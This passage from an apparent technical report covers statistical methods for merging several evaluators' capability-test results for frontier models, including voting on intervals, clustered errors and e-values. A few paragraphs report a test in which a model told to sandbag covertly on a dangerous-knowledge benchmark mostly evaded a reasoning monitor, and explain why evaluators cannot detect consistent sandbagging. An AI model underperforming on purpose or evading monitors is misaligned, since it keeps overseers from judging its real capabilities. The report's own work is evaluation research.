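Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) discuss this shortfall, known as the elicitation gap, in *Frontier Lag*. They cite work by METR in which elicitation made more difference on some agent tasks than the choice of model version. They also give an illustration in which each of nine aspects of a set-up, such as tools and reasoning settings, retains 95% of the achievable performance, so that together they retain only 63%. At that rate, a bound of 7% would correspond to about 11% with ideal elicitation, above the 10% threshold. The calculation treats the nine losses as independent, which Gringras and Salahshoor call a simplification, since one aspect can compensate for another.

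If all the evaluators miss the same useful technique, all their bounds are too low, and no way of combining them can correct this. The regulator can only add an allowance for better elicitation, and has to justify the size of that allowance with other evidence.

Refusals also push all the bounds in the same direction, because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge and set a warning threshold of 80%. The model scored 63%, which gives an upper bound of about 74%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score was 90%. Five evaluators who all counted refusals as failures would probably have agreed the model was below the threshold. Counting them as successes gives a more cautious result, and testing a version of the model trained not to refuse avoids the problem.

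Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to deal with. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning detected the sandbagging on fewer than 11% of the affected questions. The same monitor caught nearly all of it in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging by GPT-6 Astra. The experiment tested what the model can do when instructed, so it isn't evidence that the model sandbags on its own initiative.

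Suppose five evaluators each test such a model on 400 questions without knowing that it is sandbagging. Their upper bounds will be around 73%. A bound would reach the true 84.8% only if that evaluator's score were more than five standard errors above its expected value, so the median, largest and pooled bounds are all too low. Kaur explains that adding evaluators doesn't help because, if the model follows a single strategy whenever it detects a test, they see only the behavior that strategy produces, which limits how much they can learn together.

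### What recent system cards disclose

Several outside evaluators sometimes test one model for the same danger. The Future of Life Institute, which compares developers' safety practices, lists nine outside testers for OpenAI's GPT-5. SecureBio, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute tested its biological capabilities. The two government bodies also tested its cybersecurity capabilities, as did the company Pattern Labs.

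A vote also requires the evaluations to measure the same quantity. For GPT-6 Astra, two virology tests come closest to this. OpenAI ran 322 questions supplied by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and SecureBio ran its own Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) on a pre-release version. The two organisations treated refusals differently, but OpenAI's two published scores imply that the model refused about 7.3% of the 322 questions, so OpenAI's score can be recalculated without the refused questions.

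| Evaluator | Treatment of refusals | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | count as wrong | 55.8% |
| OpenAI | count as correct | 63.1% |
| OpenAI, recalculated | exclude | 60.2% |
| SecureBio | exclude | 57.8% |

Under the same scoring rule, the two results differ by only 2.4 points. If SecureBio's test was about as large as OpenAI's, the upper bounds are roughly 62% and 65%. A majority vote would return 62% with 90% coverage, while taking the larger bound would return 65% with 95% coverage. Voting would therefore lower the bound by 3 points but double the allowed error. The system card's descriptions of the two tests don't include the number of shared questions, which anyone pooling the results would need to know.

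The card's text gives both virology results as percentages without intervals. The card includes 95% intervals for some other tests, such as those of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Irregular reports its main cybersecurity result as a count, 86 of 226 challenges solved, which gives an upper bound of about 44% if the challenges are independent. Irregular's challenges differ from those in OpenAI's own cyber tests, so the results can't be combined in one vote, but a regulator could set a separate threshold for each suite and require the model to pass them all.

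OpenAI already compares each biological test with its own threshold, but it uses the model's score, while the all-must-clear rule requires an upper bound. The difference could matter for ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols. With refusals counted as correct, GPT-6 Astra scored 45.4%, and the threshold was 54%. The 95% upper bound is about 53.7%, so the model would just pass. If the regulator used a three-of-five vote and wanted a 5% error limit, each evaluator would need to report a 97% bound. That bound is about 54.8% for this test, so this evaluator would not clear the model. The threshold is also uncertain, because it comes from the performance of only 19 scientists.

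*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared the reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4, which all included a version of VCT. Only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals for its VCT results, and two reports used an early version with slightly different questions.

Evaluators may also test different versions of a model that share one name. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with the external safety filters switched off rarely refused requests for help evading DNA order screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. An evaluator who tested only the later version would have measured a much lower rate of harmful answers, and a vote combining that result with one from the early version would have mixed results for different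 systems.

Overlap between evaluators could increase under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, developers who sign the code must give outside evaluators adequate information, such as test sets and past evaluation results. This should help evaluators elicit capabilities better, but it also makes them more likely to reuse the developer's prompts. The results could be much easier to combine if the system card listed, for each suite, the number of prompts, successes and refusals, the exact model version and set-up, and which other evaluators had access to the same prompts.

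## When is another method better than voting on intervals?

Majority voting is meant for cases where only the intervals are available. Almost any further detail allows a narrower merged interval or a stronger guarantee. Results for every prompt help most, and counts of shared prompts help less. Intervals at several confidence levels can also help, and using them requires the weakest assumptions.

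### Results for every prompt

Suppose evaluators A and B each test a model on 400 prompts, 200 of which they share, and each collects its own single response to every prompt. If both publish their results prompt by prompt, whoever combines the results can put all 800 scores into one table, match the shared prompts and calculate a single interval.

The 800 marks aren't independent, because a hard prompt tends to lower both evaluators' scores. The clustered standard error, which Miller recommends for related questions, allows for this. Here, each prompt is a cluster, and the calculation has four steps:

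1. Subtract the average score from every mark.
2. Add up these deviations within each cluster.
3. Square each cluster's total, add up the squares and take the square root.
4. Divide by the number of marks.

In this invented example, the average score is 70%, so a correct response deviates by 0.3 and a wrong one by −0.7.

| Result for the prompt | Prompts | Total deviation per prompt | Square × prompts |
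|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator, correct | 280 | 0.3 | 25.2 |
| One evaluator, wrong | 120 | −0.7 | 58.8 |
| Both evaluators, both correct | 120 | 0.6 | 43.2 |
| Both evaluators, one correct | 40 | −0.4 | 6.4 |
| Both evaluators, both wrong | 40 | −1.4 | 78.4 |

The last column adds up to 212, so the standard error is √212/800, or 1.82 percentage points. The standard formula for 800 independent marks gives only 1.62. The clustered interval runs from 66.4% to 73.6% and is 7.1 points wide, compared with 9 points for one evaluator alone.

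If B had regraded A's recorded responses to the shared prompts, B's 200 marks would be copies of A's. The combiner could then delete them and calculate an ordinary interval from the remaining 600 marks. That interval would be 7.3 points wide.

If several prompts come from one source, the source should be the cluster. In Miller's measurements, clustering by problem raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. The method assumes that there are many clusters and that they are independent of each other.

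Matched results also help the combiner check whether A and B measured the same quantity. On the shared prompts, Miller's formula for paired scores gives a standard error of 3.2 points for the difference between A's and B's scores, compared with 4.6 if the combiner ignores the matching. A gap of more than about 6 points would therefore suggest that their set-ups differ.

Evaluators can publish such results without revealing the prompts. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes free software that needs only an identifier, a model name and a score for each response. The software can calculate intervals by resampling whole clusters.

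Comparisons between models can lose precision when only total scores are public. Chandrahas compared nine models' MMLU scores without their results on individual questions, and so had to construct artificial marks that matched the totals and treat the models as if they had taken separate tests. After correction for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not statistically significant. Results on individual questions could have shown that some of these gaps were significant, because the effect of question difficulty largely cancels when models are compared on the same questions.

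### Modelling how hard each prompt is

A mixed model uses the same prompt-level results but adds assumptions about how difficulty varies. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct response to prompt *i* are

μ + *b*ᵢ,

where μ is the same for all prompts and *b*ᵢ is positive for an easy prompt and negative for a hard one. The values of *b*ᵢ follow a bell curve centred on zero. The software estimates μ and the width of the bell curve from all the marks. It then averages the success rate over the whole curve to get generalised accuracy.

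If μ is 1 and the bell curve has a standard deviation of 2, the model answers a prompt of typical difficulty correctly 73% of the time. Its generalised accuracy is only 65%, because a prompt that is harder than typical lowers the success rate by more than one that is easier by the same amount raises it.

Shared prompts are useful here. With only one response to each prompt, nobody can tell a hard prompt from an unlucky response. If B collects its own responses to A's prompts, the repeated results help to separate the two. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) includes a separate term for each prompt because the study ran every prompt several times under different settings.

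NIST tested mixed models on simulated data and on results from 22 leading AI models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to its *New Report*, when a mixed model fitted the data well, it gave estimates of generalised accuracy similar to those from simpler methods, but with narrower intervals.

A combiner who uses the simple version above assumes that the prompts are independent draws, that responses to the same prompt are independent once its difficulty is known, and that difficulty follows a bell curve. The invented chemistry benchmark would violate the last assumption because its prompts have log-odds of either 2.2 or −0.8.

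The estimated difficulties can reveal some of these problems. On GPQA-Diamond, NIST found that chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates. Someone who sees such a pattern when combining results could give each subject its own average.

The model can also include a term for each evaluator to allow for differences in set-up. But with five evaluators, it would have to estimate the spread of those differences from five values, so the interval would be wide and unreliable.

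### Only the number of shared prompts

Evaluators who won't publish prompt-level results may still say how many prompts they share. Suppose two evaluators use *n*₁ and *n*₂ independent prompts, of which *n*₁₂ are common to both, along with the recorded responses and marks. If a single mark has variance σ², the correlation between the evaluators' errors follows in three steps:

1. Each score is an average, so the variances of the two scores are σ²/*n*₁ and σ²/*n*₂.
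2. Only the common marks link the scores. Each has a weight of 1/*n*₁ in one score and 1/*n*₂ in the other, so the covariance is *n*₁₂σ²/(*n*₁*n*₂).
3. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard errors, σ²/√(*n*₁*n*₂), gives

ρ = *n*₁₂/√(*n*₁*n*₂).

If the evaluators share the prompts but collect their own responses, the combiner multiplies this by the correlation derived earlier for evaluators who share all their prompts. With one response per prompt, that correlation is the intraclass correlation.

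If two evaluators each use 200 prompts and share 100 of them, along with the responses, their scores have a correlation of 100/200 = 0.5. The average of the two scores then has (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 times the variance of one score, so the pooled interval is √0.75 ≈ 0.87 times as wide as one evaluator's. At a success rate of 70%, that is 11.0 points instead of 12.7. If the evaluators shared only the prompts and the intraclass correlation were 0.375, the correlation between their scores would fall to 0.19, and the pooled interval would be 0.77 times as wide as one evaluator's.

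Averaging the two scores counts the 100 common marks twice. If the evaluators also report how many of the common responses were correct, the combiner can count them once. That leaves 300 marks and lowers the factor from 0.87 to √(200/300) ≈ 0.82.

For *K* equally precise scores with the same correlation between every pair, the average gives an interval that is

√((1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)/*K*)

times as wide as a single one.

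| Correlation ρ | 2 evaluators | 5 evaluators | Limit with many evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

In the earlier example, where evaluators share 99 coding problems and collect five responses to each, the correlation is 0.94. At that correlation, using five evaluators instead of one narrows a valid interval for generalised accuracy by only 2.4%, and new prompts would help far more.

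When evaluators have tests of different sizes, an equal average can give a wider interval than the larger test alone. Suppose one evaluator scores 400 responses and another scores 100 of those responses. The equal average has an interval 1.32 times as wide as the first evaluator's. The best weighted average gives the smaller test a weight of zero because it adds no information.

Counts of shared prompts don't include shared templates, graders or software. Suppose five evaluators share half of their marks, and the combiner assumes a correlation of 0.5. If their other prompts come from the same templates and the true correlation is 0.9, the pooled 95% interval has only 89% coverage.

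A combiner who doesn't know the correlation can assume the worst case, which is perfect correlation. The standard deviation of an average is never larger than the average of the separate standard deviations, so the combiner can centre an interval on the average score and give it the average width of the inputs. This interval has at least 95% coverage for any correlation, provided that the inputs are valid and every weighted average of their errors follows a bell curve. Scores that are averages over many independent prompts usually come close to meeting the bell-curve condition.

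For five equally wide intervals, this method gives about the same width as the majority vote and guarantees 95% coverage instead of 91.7%. But it relies on the bell-curve assumption, which would fail if the shared data had rare, large faults, and it protects less against a faulty evaluator. For evaluators 1 to 5 in the earlier worked example, it gives 48.8% to 60.8%, whereas the vote gives 47% to 57%. The results differ mainly because evaluator 5's high score pulls up the average.

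### P-values at every level

Some evaluators report enough to calculate a p-value for every possible accuracy. If a score's error follows a bell curve, the score and its standard error are enough. The combiner can then merge the p-values for each accuracy and keep the accuracies whose merged p-value is above 0.05.

The order-statistic rule, mentioned earlier with Rüger's work, multiplies the *k*-th smallest of *R* p-values by *R*/*k*. In *Exact grid-free confidence-region computation from dependent p-value functions under arbitrary dependence*, Lin (2026) shows that this is equivalent to voting on *R* intervals that each have an error level of *k*α/*R*, where α is the merged error level. The rule keeps exactly the accuracies that lie in at least *R* − *k* + 1 of these intervals.

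For five evaluators and *k* = 3, this is a majority vote over 97% intervals. If evaluators can report intervals at any confidence level, several values of *k* give the same 95% guarantee, and the combiner has to choose among them. The table compares the average width under each rule with that of one 95% interval, assuming that the evaluators' errors follow a bell curve and that every pair of errors has the same correlation.

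| *k* | Intervals that must contain the value | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all five 99% intervals | 0.72 | 0.89 | 1.17 |
| 2 | four of five 98% intervals | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.13 |
| 3 | three of five 97% intervals | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | any of five 95% intervals | 1.59 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

The intersection of five 99% intervals is narrower than a single 95% interval if the correlation is below about 0.72. But one faulty evaluator can make the intersection miss the true value every time. If one interval is worthless, keeping the values that lie in at least four of five 98% intervals still guarantees 92% coverage, and keeping those in at least three of five 97% intervals guarantees 94%.

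The intersection also works with unequal error levels that add up to 5%. The combiner might use a 97% interval from an evaluator with a large test and 99.5% intervals from the other four. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregating Conformal Prediction Sets via α-Allocation*, choose the levels that make merged prediction sets as small as possible. If they use the same data to choose the levels and build the sets, the coverage guarantee is only approximate and requires a large data set. Splitting the data restores the exact guarantee. Evaluators who report one interval each can avoid the problem by agreeing on the levels in advance.

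Another rule takes twice the average p-value. The average alone isn't valid, because dependence can double its error rate (Wang, 2024, *Combining p-values under dependence and optimal transport*). For the earlier p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.60, twice the average is 0.34, while the order-statistic rule with *k* = 3 gives 0.05. The average is more sensitive to the single large p-value. In Wang's simulations with 100 p-values, the ranking of several rules by power almost reversed between weak and strong correlation.

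### Averaging e-values

An e-value measures evidence against a hypothesis in a form that is easier to combine. Ramdas and Wang define it as a test statistic that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. It can be read as the payoff from a one-pound bet against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the bet can't make a profit on average.

Suppose an evaluator tests the hypothesis that a model's accuracy is 60%, and decides before the test to bet on 70%. Each correct response multiplies the stake by 0.7/0.6, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.3/0.4. If the hypothesis is true, the expected multiplier is 0.6 × 0.7/0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3/0.4 = 1. If 70 out of 100 independent responses are correct, the stake grows by a factor of 8.7, which is the e-value.

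By Markov's inequality, the e-value for a true hypothesis reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20. Someone combining evaluations can therefore exclude an accuracy at the 5% level when the e-value for that accuracy is 20 or more. Averaging e-values keeps this guarantee however they depend on each other, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values.

The majority vote over 97% intervals is a special case of averaging e-values. Let each evaluator's e-value be 1/0.03 ≈ 33.3 if the p-value is at most 0.03, and zero otherwise. The average of five such e-values reaches 20 exactly when at least three of them are nonzero. Lin proves a more general version, in which each e-value can rise in several steps and the combiner votes at several confidence levels.

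Other e-values also reflect how strong each evaluator's evidence is. If one evaluator has an e-value of 200 against some accuracy and the other four have zero, the average is 40, so the combiner excludes that accuracy, whereas a majority vote would keep it. Averaging helps if that evaluator ran a much larger test, but it also lets a single faulty evaluator exclude the true value.

If the evaluators' e-values are independent, the combiner can multiply them. Five e-values of 3 have a product of 243, while their average is 3. Ramdas and Wang show that multiplication is also valid when evaluators work in sequence and each ensures that its e-value is valid given all earlier results. An evaluator could meet this condition by using fresh prompts, but not by regrading old responses.

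E-values usually make intervals wider. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and an evaluator bets equally on accuracies above and below the one under test. Even with the best choice of bets, the interval extends 2.72 standard errors on either side of the score instead of 1.96, which makes it 39% wider. Averaging five identical e-values doesn't narrow it.

### A simulation with dependent data

Older rules for merging p-values can give much narrower intervals, but they assume the p-values are independent. Fisher's rule adds up the logarithms of the p-values, and Stouffer's rule converts them to positions on a bell curve and adds those. If five evaluators grade the same responses and all obtain a p-value of 0.10, Fisher's rule gives 0.011 and Stouffer's gives 0.002, because both count the same evidence five times. The order-statistic rule with *k* = 3 gives 0.17.

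Lin tested these rules in two simulations with 20,000 runs per setting. In the first, Lin randomly split 900 observations 20 times, each time using a quarter to fit a prediction model and the rest to calibrate it. Each split produced a p-value for every possible value of one new observation. In the second, 20 estimates of the same number had bell-curve errors, with the same correlation between every pair. The table shows results at the 95% level for one setting of each simulation. Widths are relative to the width of the interval from a single split or estimate.

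| Rule | Coverage, random splits | Width | Coverage, estimates with ρ = 0.5 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | 75.3% | 0.55 | 83.5% | 0.52 |
| Stouffer | 64.3% | 0.43 | 81.3% | 0.49 |
| All 20 of 20, 99.75% intervals | 99.5% | 1.62 | 96.3% | 0.87 |
| At least 11 of 20, 97.5% intervals | 97.5% | 1.18 | 99.8% | 1.12 |
| Votes at several levels | 98.9% | 1.38 | 98.6% | 1.01 |

Fisher's and Stouffer's rules had coverage far below 95% in both simulations, while the voting rules always had coverage above 95%. With random splits, the voting rules gave wider intervals than a single split did. With correlated estimates, the intersection of all 20 intervals was narrower than a single interval.

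The random splits exaggerate the problem for evaluators because all 20 p-values concern the same new observation, which may be an outlier. The same was true in the earlier tests of prediction sets. The correlated estimates are more like AI evaluations, although few models have 20 evaluators with equally precise results.

Lin's figures for Fisher and Stouffer also don't measure how badly ordinary pooling would do, because Lin merged two-sided p-values, which don't indicate whether an estimate is too high or too low. Averaging the 20 estimates as if they were independent would give an interval with only about 45% coverage at ρ = 0.5.

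Knowing the correlation would allow voting to produce a much narrower interval. Lin calculated that when ρ = 0.5, a vote that keeps values contained in at least 11 of 20 intervals reaches 95% coverage even if each interval has only 86% coverage. The merged interval was then 0.74 times as wide as a single 95% interval, almost as narrow as the interval from the correctly pooled average, at 0.72. Lin warns that coverage can fall if the assumed dependence is wrong.

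### Choosing a method from what is available

The table below compares the methods for five evaluators who each score 400 recorded responses to different prompts, 200 of which are common to all five. Their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Widths are again multiples of one evaluator's 95% interval. Every method requires all the evaluators to be estimating the same quantity.

| What the combiner knows | Method | What it assumes | Width and coverage |
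|---|---|---|---|
| Results for every prompt | Remove copied marks and calculate one interval, clustered by prompt or source | Many independent clusters and sound marking | 0.58, 95% |
| Results for every prompt, with repeated responses | Mixed model | As above, and the difficulty model fits | Narrower than simpler methods in NIST's tests, 95% |
| Scores and overlap counts | Average the scores, using the calculated correlation | Bell-curve errors and no other shared source of error | 0.77, 95% |
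| Scores and standard errors | Average the scores and keep the average width | Valid standard errors and jointly bell-curve errors | 1.00, at least 95% |
| Intervals at any level, no faulty evaluator | Intersection of 99% intervals | Every interval is valid | 0.89, at least 95% |
| Intervals at any level, perhaps one faulty evaluator | Majority vote over 97% intervals | At least four intervals are valid | 1.11, at least 94% |
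| E-values for every accuracy | Average them and keep accuracies below 20 | Every e-value is valid | 1.19 in Lin's test with 20 estimates, at least 95% |
| Only 95% intervals | Majority vote | Every interval is valid | 1.00, at least 91.7% |
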